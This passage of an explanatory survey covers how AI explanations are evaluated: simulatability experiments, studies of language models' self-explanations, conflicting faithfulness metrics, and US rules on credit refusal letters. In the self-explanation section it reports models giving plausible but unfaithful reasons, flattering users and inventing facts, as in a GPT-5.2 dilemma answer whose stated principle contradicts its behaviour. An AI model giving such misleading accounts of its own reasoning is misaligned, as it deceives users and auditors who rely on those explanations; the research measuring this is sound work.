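Doshi-Velez and Kim also described tests of *simulatability*. Lipton used the term to mean that a person could work through the model's calculations, but here it means only that a person can predict the output. In a *forward* test, the person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In a *counterfactual* test, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predicts the output for an altered input.

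Suppose the bank tells the applicant that each late payment takes 0.05 off her score and that she missed the threshold by 0.05. She can predict that with one fewer late payment she would have got the loan. If the bank writes only "because of your debts", she has to guess whether one fewer late payment would have been enough. Tests like this measure understanding by comparing a person's prediction for a given input with the model's actual output.

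Tests in which people predict a model's output are easy to run badly. LIME explanations can display the model's predicted probability, so a participant in a forward test may read the answer from the explanation. Someone who knows the subject can also do well without understanding the model, by giving the correct answer whenever the model is likely to be right.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed their tests to avoid both problems. In forward tests, they explained one set of inputs and asked about another. They also chose inputs so that the model was wrong half the time. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some predicted whether a network would classify a film review as positive or negative, and others predicted whether a network would classify someone's income as above $50,000 from census data. Each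 participant made predictions without explanations, then studied explanations and answered the same questions again.

The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. Anchor gives conditions under which the output is very likely to stay the same. Prototype shows a similar case that the model has learned to use for comparison. Decision Boundary edits the input step by step until the output flips, and Composite combines the other four methods.

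| Method | Film reviews | Census data | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The first two columns and the last two divide the same 2,166 answers in different ways. Average accuracy without explanations was between 63% and 71%. Only LIME on census data and Prototype in counterfactual tests gave statistically significant improvements at the 5% level. With 20 comparisons, one such result would be expected by chance alone. No group answered the questions twice without explanations, so practice may account for part of the gains. The results therefore give little reason to think that these methods help people much, but most margins of error were around 10 points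 either way, so the study could easily have missed a useful improvement.

In one failure, the network had called "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet". In the altered review, several words had changed and "bittersweet" had become "teary". Anchor's condition covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it didn't help participants predict that the network would call the altered review negative. Across all the methods, 7 of 13 answers to this question were right.

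### Understanding a model without using it better

People who can predict a model don't necessarily make better decisions with it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited 1,250 people online to estimate the prices of New York apartments. Four groups had the help of a linear model, and a fifth had no model. The four versions of the model differed in whether people could see its weights and whether it used two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. All four made the same predictions for the apartments in the experiment, so any difference in behaviour between those groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

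People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. However, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature black box did, although the model was more accurate than the participants. The model's price was far too high for two unusual apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and people who could see the weights were less likely to correct this mistake than people who couldn't.

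Three further experiments, which brought the total number of participants to 3,800, suggest that the weights distracted people. When the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, the difference almost disappeared. People who saw all eight weights were also worse at predicting the model's output than every other group, including people who saw a black box, although the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. A loan officer who has used the same formula for years might do better than lay people seeing a model for the first time. But the finding supports the human-centred view, because the people given the most complete description of the model were the least able to predict its output.

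### Language models that give their own reasons

If the bank used a large language model, it could ask the model why it had refused someone. The answer would probably be fluent and plausible, but *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that such explanations can be coherent and still misleading, because models may flatter users, invent facts or reproduce biases. It also argues that many existing tests of faithfulness don't suit these explanations. For example, a researcher might delete the words an explanation relies on and check whether the prediction changes. This makes sense for a list of important words, but it is less clear what to delete when the model's reason is a general principle.

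Simulation tests avoid this problem. Let x be a question, y the model's answer, e its explanation and x′ an altered question. In the version set out in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor P, which may be a person or another model, guesses the answer to x′ twice:

ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′)

ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

The explanation is useful if the second guess matches the model's answer more often than the first. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that explains, "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'". This policy would be foolish, but an auditor could use the explanation, if accurate, to predict which harmless requests the model will refuse and which harmful ones it will answer.

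Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 30%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases about heart disease, income, moral dilemmas and other subjects. In most pairs, the cases were real records that differed in at most two features. The predictors were five language models, some of them among the 18. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, with gains between 11% and 37%.

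A small part of this benefit came from information specific to the model being predicted. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer, the gain was consistently smaller, falling from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3 models. Explanations from a different model still provided around nine tenths of the benefit or more.

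Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the altered case wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. The principle sounds reasonable and fits the first answer, but it can't be the rule the model was following.

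Predicting a model's decisions well doesn't prove that its stated reason is the true one either. If the bank's model relied on postcodes but gave income as its reason, someone who believed it would still predict well on files where income and postcode changed together. Taking altered cases from real records keeps them realistic, but it also preserves these correlations.

### Explanations of unusual behaviour

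Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *Would this change your answer?* They looked for unexpected behaviour in models' responses to open-ended prompts, mostly from real users, and edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, the model Gemma misread some code and gave the wrong range for its output in 26 of 30 attempts. The code had parameters called "max" and "min" that didn't serve as a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

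Five language models, some weak and some strong, then had to predict whether particular edits would change such behaviour. Two models' explanations of their own behaviour didn't help any of the five. Karvonen and colleagues also used the results of earlier experiments to train the two models to give better explanations. These helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

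Access to the model's internal activity didn't help either. Karvonen and colleagues gave predictors three tools for reading this activity, all of which had helped uncover behaviour that researchers had trained into models in other studies. None improved on predictions from the text alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour. But one tool, which describes the activity in words, explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The comparison excluded tools that alter the model's activity, since using one would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictors were supposed to predict.

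Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. A patient's record contains a few named features, and a model can plausibly identify which of them mattered. In a long conversation, the cause may be a parameter name or a turn of phrase that nobody would think to mention. The positive result is somewhat reassuring for an auditor who wants to know how a model handles ordinary loan files, but the negative result is more relevant if she is investigating a strange mistake.

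### Whether automatic scores predict human performance

The predictors in both studies were language models, and people may not benefit from the same explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions, with and without its explanations. The explanations raised the volunteers' average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The volunteers' accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance.

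One participant predicted an answer correctly, then read GPT-4's explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The participant inferred that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous and switched to the wrong prediction. Hase and Bansal likewise found no sign that the explanations people rated highly were more helpful for prediction. A bank that asked customers which letters they found most helpful might choose letters that made them more confident without making them better informed.

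Explanations helped language models standing in for the volunteers far more, raising a weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average and a stronger one's by about 15. The comparison isn't exact, because these averages cover explanations from three models and the volunteers saw only GPT-4's. But even on the questions the volunteers answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. A large gain with automated predictors is therefore weak evidence that people will gain too.

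The evidence for a link between fidelity and human performance is better. In the house-price experiment by Plumb and colleagues, people needed fewer steps to reach a target price with the model trained for higher fidelity. Simple measures of size also have some value, since people found the transparent apartment model easier to predict with two features than with eight. But LIME fits its surrogate to the network the same way whatever the subject, and in Hase and Bansal's study it improved people's predictions about census data but not film reviews.

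A calculation shows how both kinds of result can arise. Suppose explanation A implies the right loan decision for 98% of altered files, but it has 30 terms and applicants apply it correctly only 60% of the time. Explanation B implies the right decision for 85% of files, but it has two terms and applicants apply it correctly 95% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, and two errors cancel out because there are only two possible decisions, applicants predict correctly with probability

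A: 0.98·0.60 + 0.02·0.40 = 0.596

B: 0.85·0.95 + 0.15·0.05 = 0.815

A would score higher on an automatic test of fidelity, but B would do better in a test on applicants. If applicants found both equally easy to apply, the more faithful one would do better on both tests. This may be why higher fidelity helped in the house-price experiment, where the explanations took the same form for both models. Fidelity scores are probably a fair guide when a bank is improving one kind of letter, but they are a poor guide when it is choosing between a letter, a chart and a list of 30 weights.

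## Why faithfulness metrics disagree and whether the use can decide

A bank that wants to compare explanations without recruiting human participants has dozens of metrics to choose from. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) found 362 publications that introduced or used such metrics, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. The number of metrics in the earlier reviews it compares ranges from six to 86, partly because some reviews cover only one field or one type of explanation, and some had already grouped similar metrics.

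Many of the 41 groups measure different qualities, such as how short an explanation is or how quickly a method produces it, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. Disagreement is more troubling when metrics that are all supposed to measure faithfulness rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine why this happens and what could justify choosing one metric over another.

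### Three metrics and how they come apart

Yeh and colleagues proposed *infidelity* in 2019 as a metric for attributions. It measures how badly an attribution predicts changes in the score s when the input x changes:

infidelity = average of ( φ·I − [ s(x) − s(x − I) ] )²

Here φ is the attribution and I is a change that the analyst subtracts from the input. The dot product φ·I is the sum of each feature's attribution times its change, and it gives the drop in the score that the attribution predicts. The analyst decides how to draw I. A lower value of the metric is better.

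DeYoung and colleagues proposed two metrics in 2020 for rationales, which name a set of features R without giving numbers:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because the score falls when someone removes the features it names. It has low sufficiency, because the score stays high when someone removes everything else. (The name is confusing, since a rationale that is perfectly sufficient scores zero.)

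Infidelity can rank the same explanations differently depending on how the analyst draws the perturbation I. In the earlier network, f = 2·x₁ + x₂·x₃, the features are savings, income and years in the job, all equal to 1 for the applicant. Gradient times input gives them attributions of (2, 1, 1), and the Shapley values are (2, 0.5, 0.5). The table compares the drops in score that each method predicts with the actual drops.

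| Removed | Actual drop | Predicted by (2, 1, 1) | Predicted by (2, 0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Income | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Years | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Savings and income | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Savings and years | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Income and years | 1 | 2 | 1 |

When the analyst removes one feature at a time, gradient times input (2, 1, 1) has an infidelity of 0 and Shapley (2, 0.5, 0.5) has 1/6, so gradient times input scores better. When she removes two at a time, the infidelities are 1/3 and 1/6, so Shapley scores better. If she mixes single and paired removals, gradient times input scores better whenever more than half are single. Nothing about the network determines what that proportion should be.

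The attribution (2.5, 0.5, 0.5) does better on pairs than either of these, and it is the best possible because it predicts all three pair removals exactly, giving an infidelity of 0. But savings add exactly 2 to this applicant's score whatever happens to her other features, so an explanation can get a perfect result on this version of the metric and still give the wrong figure for savings.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree about the same explanation. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has more than three late payments *or* a debt ratio above 0.6. An applicant fails on both counts, and her refusal letter gives "late payments" as the reason. Let a refusal score 1 and a loan score 0. The bank would still refuse her if her file contained only the late payments, so sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, which is perfect. It would also refuse her without the late payments, because of her debt ratio,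 so comprehensiveness is 1 − 1 = 0, which is the worst result.

A second bank refuses only people who have more than three late payments *and* a debt ratio above 0.6. It sends the same applicant the same letter. Her late payments alone would not have led to a refusal, so sufficiency is 1, the worst result. But without them she would have got the loan, so comprehensiveness is also 1, the best result. The letter is true in a different sense at each bank, and only at the second could she have got a loan by paying on time.

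Shanklin and colleagues prove a stricter result, that the metrics can rank explanations in opposite orders for a single output of one model. Their model has four features and gives a score of 20 when all are present. In this table, infidelity is measured by removing one feature at a time, and the rationale is the two features with the largest attributions.

| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
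|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one metric. The model is ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its score. Removing feature 1 lowers the score by 12 points, more than removing any other feature, but the model scores only 1 with features 1 and 2 alone. Adding feature 3 raises the score to 19.

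Such combined effects are the source of the conflict between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Adding their definitions gives

comprehensiveness + sufficiency = [ s(x) − s(nothing) ] + [ s(x) − s(only R) − s(x without R) + s(nothing) ]

where "nothing" is the input with every feature removed. The first bracket is the same for every rationale. The second is the interaction between the rationale and the remaining features, which is zero if they contribute separately. The two metrics then have a fixed total, so the rationale that wins on one wins on the other. At the bank that refuses people for either fault, the interaction is −1 and both metrics are 0. At the bank that requires both faults, the interaction is +1 and both are 1.

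The lender's original formula has no interactions between features, so the two metrics agree on every pair of rationales for any applicant and baseline. For the same reason, multiplying each feature's weight by its distance from the baseline gives an attribution with zero infidelity, no matter how many features the analyst removes.

### Comparisons, assessments and aggregation

To make the differences between metrics visible, Shanklin and colleagues break each metric into three choices. The *comparisons* are the altered inputs on which the analyst runs the model. The *assessment rule* defines which response to an altered input counts in the explanation's favour. The *aggregation* turns the assessments into one number, usually by averaging. In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation e is

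A over x′ of [ ℓ( s(x), s(x′) ) ]

where x′ is an altered input, ℓ is the assessment rule and A is the aggregation. The explanation can enter through the choice of altered inputs, as in comprehensiveness, or through the assessment rule, as in infidelity. A metric fits the framework only if it doesn't use the model's scores to choose the comparisons, and if its assessments depend on nothing in the model except the two scores.

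They rewrite eight existing metrics this way and check that each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. The eight fall into three families.

| Family | Metric | How the analyst alters the input | What counts in the explanation's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | Changes features at random | Attributions predict the drop in the score |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Replaces random sets of a fixed size | Summed attributions rise and fall with the drop |
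| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | Removes the rationale | The score drops |
| Dependence | Area over the perturbation curve | Scrambles the top-ranked regions of an image, one after another | The score drops early |
| Dependence | Prediction gap on important features | Adds noise to the top-ranked features | The score moves, up or down |
| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency | Removes everything but the rationale | The score stays high |
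| Retained support and invariance | Insertion | Restores the top-ranked pixels to a blurred image | The score recovers early |
| Retained support and invariance | Prediction gap on unimportant features | Adds noise to the other features | The score stays put |

Changing any one of the three choices can change the result. For example, faithfulness correlation aggregates by correlation instead of averaging squared errors. On the applicant's file, it gives both (2, 1, 1) and (2, 0.5, 0.5) a perfect result of 1, whether the analyst removes single features or pairs. It also gives (100, 0, 0) a perfect result, because a correlation depends only on whether two lists rise and fall together. That might be acceptable if the bank only wants to know which feature matters most, but it would be useless for checking a letter that states amounts.

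The rule for assessing the change in output matters when a refusal letter cites something in the applicant's favour. Suppose the letter lists her ten years in the same job as a reason for the refusal, when they made it less likely. Removing them makes the refusal more certain, so comprehensiveness is negative. The prediction gap on important features ignores the direction of the change, so the letter would score as faithful.

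Petsiuk and colleagues designed insertion and a related metric, deletion, for image classifiers in 2018, but the two make different comparisons. For insertion, the analyst starts with a blurred image, restores the pixels in the order of their attributions, and measures the area under the curve of the original class's score. A larger area is better. For deletion, she starts with the full image and sets pixels to zero in the same order, and a smaller area is better. Intuitively, a good ranking of pixels should do well on both.

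But suppose a network computes savings + 2·income·years, again with every feature equal to 1. Two explanations both rank income first but disagree about which feature comes second.

| Ranking | Scores while restoring | Scores while deleting |
|---|---|---|
| Income, years, savings | 0, 0, 2, 3 | 3, 1, 1, 0 |
| Income, savings, years | 0, 0, 1, 3 | 3, 1, 0, 0 |

The first ranking scores better on insertion, because restoring years adds 2 to the output once income is back. The second scores better on deletion, because once income is gone, removing years changes nothing and only removing savings lowers the output further. The average height of the curve is 1.17 for the first ranking and 0.83 for the second on both metrics, but a higher average is better on insertion and worse on deletion.

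### Whether one metric is correct

Disagreement between metrics could have several causes. Researchers might hold rival concepts of faithfulness, as people do of fairness. They might share a concept that leaves details open, and fill in those details differently. Or they might all be trying to measure the same quantity, with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue for the second cause. They call faithfulness "incompletely specified" because it requires an explanation's claim about the model to be accurate but doesn't determine what that claim is.

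The metrics in the reversals above give different results because they define different quantities. Measurement error can't explain those reversals, since everyone knows the formula 2·x₁ + x₂·x₃ and the arithmetic is correct. It can explain some other disagreements. Two analysts might agree on which altered inputs matter but approximate them differently, or one might use unnatural inputs on which the model behaves oddly. Such disagreements don't show that faithfulness is incompletely specified, just as two thermometers with different readings don't show that temperature is.

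The defender of a single metric could say that only one of these quantities is really faithfulness. For rationales, a natural choice is to require both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. At both of the banks that looked at late payments and debts, a letter that named both faults would have scored perfectly on each metric. This standard is reasonable, but the letter would be the same at the two banks, even though the applicant has to fix both faults at one and fixing either is enough at the other. Naming every feature also passes both tests in cases like these, so the analyst needs a penalty for length, and someone has to decide how much comprehensiveness to give up for each feature removed.

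Choosing a single correct metric for attributions raises a different problem, because the metric can determine which method scores best, whatever the model. If the analyst measures infidelity by removing one feature at a time, occlusion scores a perfect zero on every model, because it records the drop from removing each feature. If she weights the removals as Kernel SHAP does, and requires the attributions to match the model's output exactly for the full file and the baseline, Shapley values score best on every model, because Kernel SHAP finds them by minimising that same error. A bank that used this second test to justify choosing Shapley values would be making a circular argument.

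Averaging several metrics still requires choosing which ones to include. Of the three attributions for the four-feature model, (2, 4, 3, 1) has the best average rank across all three metrics, but the three attributions tie if sufficiency is left out.

The positive argument for incomplete specification seems strong. A claim has to be definite to be accurate, and the usual forms of explanation don't make definite claims. "Late payments" can mean that the refusal depended on them or that they were enough for it. An attribution of 0.5 for income can mean that losing her income would lower the applicant's score by half a point, which is false, or that half a point is income's fair share of her score, which is at least defensible. If the bank wrote "losing your income, with nothing else changed, would lower your score by 1", an auditor could check the sentence without choosing among eight metrics.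 Shanklin and colleagues name as a close precedent the work of Jacovi and Goldberg, who called the requirement that explanations be faithful "vague and incomplete" and proposed that an explanation should be faithful to the causal chain that people read into it.

Shanklin and colleagues' case against rival concepts is weaker. They argue that all eight metrics share one standard of accuracy because each compares a claim with the model's scores. But their framework includes only metrics that work this way, so the agreement follows partly from how they chose the metrics. The framework excludes Ayonrinde and Jaburi's explanatory faithfulness, which requires an explanation's intermediate steps to match the model's, and tests that retrain the model after removing features. If two networks have the same scores but different inner workings, any explanation must get the same result for both on all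 eight metrics, whereas a test of intermediate steps could tell the networks apart. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales for prediction models. It holds up well there, but across the field as a whole, researchers do seem to have rival concepts too.

Azzolin and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the same disagreements, questioning whether faithfulness is a sensible design goal at all for neural networks that work on graphs. The reversals do not require going that far. Once someone has fixed the claim, the comparisons and the aggregation, the question of whether an explanation is faithful has an answer, though they still have to explain why those choices suit the purpose.

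### What American law requires of a refusal letter

The refused applicant's letter is a good test of whether a purpose can settle such choices, because the law specifies the letter's purpose and some of its contents. Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976 to require lenders to give reasons. According to the history that Shanklin and colleagues review, the requirement was meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain themselves, and to show applicants where they fell short so they could improve their record or correct a mistake in it.

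The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, publishes an official interpretation of the details. Besides the duty to give the principal reasons and to draw them from what the lender actually considered, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* contains these points, among others:

- The rule sets no number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
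- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.
- The lender must give the actual reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant, as with "age of automobile".
- If one factor, such as a bankruptcy, led to an automatic refusal, the letter must name it.

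In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, two of which concerned credit denials based on complex models. The first, from 2022, said that lenders' duty to give accurate reasons applies in full when they use complex algorithms. The second, which the CFPB (2024) published in the Federal Register, addressed whether lenders using AI may pick reasons from the agency's sample forms even when those reasons are inaccurate. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) explains that the agency now wants to issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces compliance burdens, and that it is cutting back its enforcement. It adds that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final".

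Such guidance doesn't bind lenders, and the official interpretation listed above was not among the withdrawn documents. Lenders must therefore still give accurate reasons, but there are fewer official statements about how this duty applies to neural networks, and the federal agency is less likely to enforce it. States and other federal regulators keep overlapping powers.

The other change was the CFPB's April 2026 final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*. Its summary mentions unintended discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes, but not refusal letters. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the rule, which takes effect on July 21, 2026, removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a policy's unequal results. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the rule keeps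 both the duty to give reasons and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Accurate letters may even matter more as a result, because what a lender actually considered is central to a claim of different treatment, and a letter that gives an innocent reason could hide it.

### Choosing the reasons with Shapley values

In 2022 Nair and colleagues at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons when the model is too complex to read. The bank later filed a patent application for the method.

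1. Group related features into factors that a letter can name, such as several measures of credit history.
2. Choose the profile of an approved applicant as the reference.
3. Divide the difference between the refused applicant's score and the reference's score among the factors, using Shapley values. The score is the log-odds of default, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the estimated probability of default, so a higher score is worse.
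4. Name the k factors with the largest shares.

Nair and colleagues presented this as a way to produce letters. Shanklin and colleagues show that it also contains a hidden metric. Replace a random group of t of the applicant's m factors with the reference's values. Give each group a probability proportional to

1 / [ C(m, t)·t·(m − t) ]

where C(m, t) is the number of groups of that size. For each group, record how far the score falls and what fraction of the letter's factors the group contains. The correlation between these two numbers is the letter's faithfulness. Among letters of the same length, it gives exactly the same ranking as the average Shapley share of the factors they name. A bank that used the procedure could therefore not cite a high result on this metric as independent evidence that its letters are faithful.

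The reconstruction is useful because it breaks one decision, "use Shapley values", into smaller ones that people can debate. Shanklin and colleagues examine two of them, which reference to choose and how to treat interacting factors.

### What the purpose of the letter settles

They conclude that the reference should be an applicant who only just qualified. A refusal letter explains why the bank refused an applicant rather than approving her, and if she wants to qualify, she needs to know how she differs from people who only just qualified, not from those who qualified easily. The procedure allows such a reference, but Nair and colleagues' own illustration uses a profile at the 75th percentile of every feature, measured in the favourable direction.

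Under the lender's original formula, the principal reason for the refusal depends on whom the refused applicant is compared with. Compared with the average applicant, as in the earlier Shapley example, she loses more on her debts than on her late payments. But suppose that people who just pass have on average one late payment and a debt ratio of 0.5, which gives a score of exactly 0.65, the threshold. Compared with them, she loses nothing on debts and 0.05 on late payments. That 0.05 is her whole shortfall, so her late payments become the principal reason.

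The CFPB's comment gives two example methods a bank may use to choose reasons. It can compare the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, or with all applicants. Shanklin and colleagues cite the first method to support a reference near the threshold. But a bank may lawfully use the second and name a different reason, which weakens that support. Their stronger argument rests on the letter's purpose, because an applicant who wants to know what she lacked can make little use of a comparison with people who mostly had more than they needed.

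Since a lender need not say how much each factor counted, the letter is a rationale, and infidelity can't score it. Infidelity and related metrics could still test the attribution behind the letter, but its numbers don't need to be perfectly accurate if the applicant sees only the names of the factors.

The purpose of discouraging discrimination is also relevant to the choice between sufficiency and comprehensiveness, although Shanklin and colleagues leave assessment rules to later work. Suppose a bank illegally refuses everyone who is unmarried, and also refuses everyone with a debt ratio above 0.6. An unmarried applicant with a ratio of 0.7 receives a letter that names only her debts. Its sufficiency is perfect, since the debts alone would have led to a refusal, so an auditor who relied on that metric would pass the letter. Its comprehensiveness is zero, and only a letter that named both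 factors would score well on that metric. The rule against leaving out a principal reason also favors comprehensiveness. But when a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the comment requires the lender to name that factor, which was enough by itself, and makes no exception for an applicant who would have failed anyway. The regulation seems to require sufficiency in some places and comprehensiveness in others.

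### Factors that count only together

Interactions are harder. In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation (the share of the credit limit in use) raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments and recent credit inquiries each raise the log-odds independently, by 3 and 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving short history and high utilisation 2 each, so a letter with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. The table compares this letter with two other possible ones.

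| Letter names | Average Shapley share | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and inquiries | 2.75 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Credit history and missed payments | 2.5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Credit history and utilisation | 2 | 4 | 5.5 |

The Shapley procedure and sufficiency favour the first letter. Comprehensiveness favours the second, because bringing a short credit history up to the reference removes the whole joint effect of 4, and removing the missed payments takes off another 3. (A letter with utilisation in place of credit history would do equally well.)

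Suppose the applicant needed her log-odds to be 3.5 lower to get the loan. Fixing just one of the two problems in the Shapley letter would lower them by only 3 or 2.5. Bringing her utilisation down would lower them by 4, and she could probably do that by paying off a credit card, but the letter doesn't mention utilisation. If the credit bureau had recorded her utilisation wrongly, the letter would also give her no reason to check the entry.

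If the bank ranks factors by how much each would help if it alone changed, the ranking fails in the opposite case, where the model adds a penalty if *either* of two factors is bad. An applicant for whom both are bad gains nothing by fixing only one, so the rule attributes none of the penalty to either factor, even though the model applies it to her. Shapley values would attribute half to each. Shanklin and colleagues therefore reject neither approach, but they say that anyone who ranks reasons by Shapley share has to explain why dividing up joint effects should decide what the applicant hears about first.

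Comprehensiveness for the whole letter comes closest to what the applicant needs, because it measures how much she would gain by fixing everything the letter names. It handles both kinds of joint effect correctly as long as she fixes everything. But in this example it treats credit history and utilisation as interchangeable, although she can change her utilisation within weeks and lengthen her credit history only by waiting. A metric that accounted for this difference would need information about applicants that no model contains.

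Regulation B offers little help here because it is most definite for models on which the metrics already agree. Both of the CFPB's example methods compare an applicant's score on each factor with an average score on that factor, so they assume a model that scores factors separately. For such a model, Shapley values with a reference near the threshold reproduce the first method exactly, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency would choose the same letter. Other methods are acceptable if their results are "substantially similar" to those of the examples, a condition that Shanklin and colleagues don't discuss. When two factors count only in combination, neither has its own score, so it is unclear what a similar result would be.

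The bank could therefore abuse its choice of metric by drafting all three letters and then adopting whichever metric favours the one it prefers to send. Shanklin and colleagues recommend reporting the choices behind a metric and the reasons for them, and an auditor could also ask for both before the bank has seen any results. With only four factors, the bank could also name them all, since four is the most the CFPB considers helpful. But if the bank used a network with 200 credit bureau fields, it would still have to choose which four to name.

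## Whether explanation metrics can be validated

Suppose the bank will judge refusal letters by comprehensiveness, meaning how far the score falls without the factors that a letter names. To score the applicant "without" her debt ratio, an analyst has to run the network on an altered file, and the result may depend as much on the method of alteration as on the debts. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a procedure can measure something reliably even though it is the wrong thing to measure. A bank can also have good reasons for its choice of metric but use a procedure that measures something else.

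### Inputs that the model has never seen

In a hypothetical example, a network gives a photograph a 90% probability of showing a cat, and an explanation names the ear as the reason. An analyst paints a black square over the ear, and the probability falls to 40%. When she paints the same square over a patch of wallpaper instead, the probability falls to 45%. The network never saw black squares in training, and most of the fall comes from the square itself. Only 5 of the 50 points seem to come from losing the ear, so the first test is weak evidence for the explanation.

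Such a picture is an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the training data. The same thing happens with loan files. If the analyst sets income to zero for someone with ten years in the same job, she creates an applicant unlike anyone in the bank's records, and nothing in training determined how the network should score that applicant.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their network classified 76.68% of test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held most of the information a network needs, and the first network failed mainly because the damaged photographs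 were unlike those it was trained on.

Researchers still use plain removal. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) ranks explanation methods by setting 196 image patches to zero one at a time. On one large dataset, its own method scores 0.382 and the best rival scores 0.369, a difference that a statistical test finds unlikely to be due to chance. However, the test can't rule out that the method scores higher only because removing the patches it chooses produces stranger pictures.

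### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, for RemOve And Retrain, which works as follows.

1. Use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10% of pixels with the average colour, and make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on each copy.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the method is supposed to have found the pixels that mattered.
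5. Compare the result with removing random pixels and with removing the pixels that an edge filter picks out. Neither of these uses the model at all.

They applied ROAR to 18 methods on three collections of photographs, which required 540 altered datasets. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals) did worse than random removal at every level and on every collection. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image, as SmoothGrad does, didn't help. But two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random removal. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

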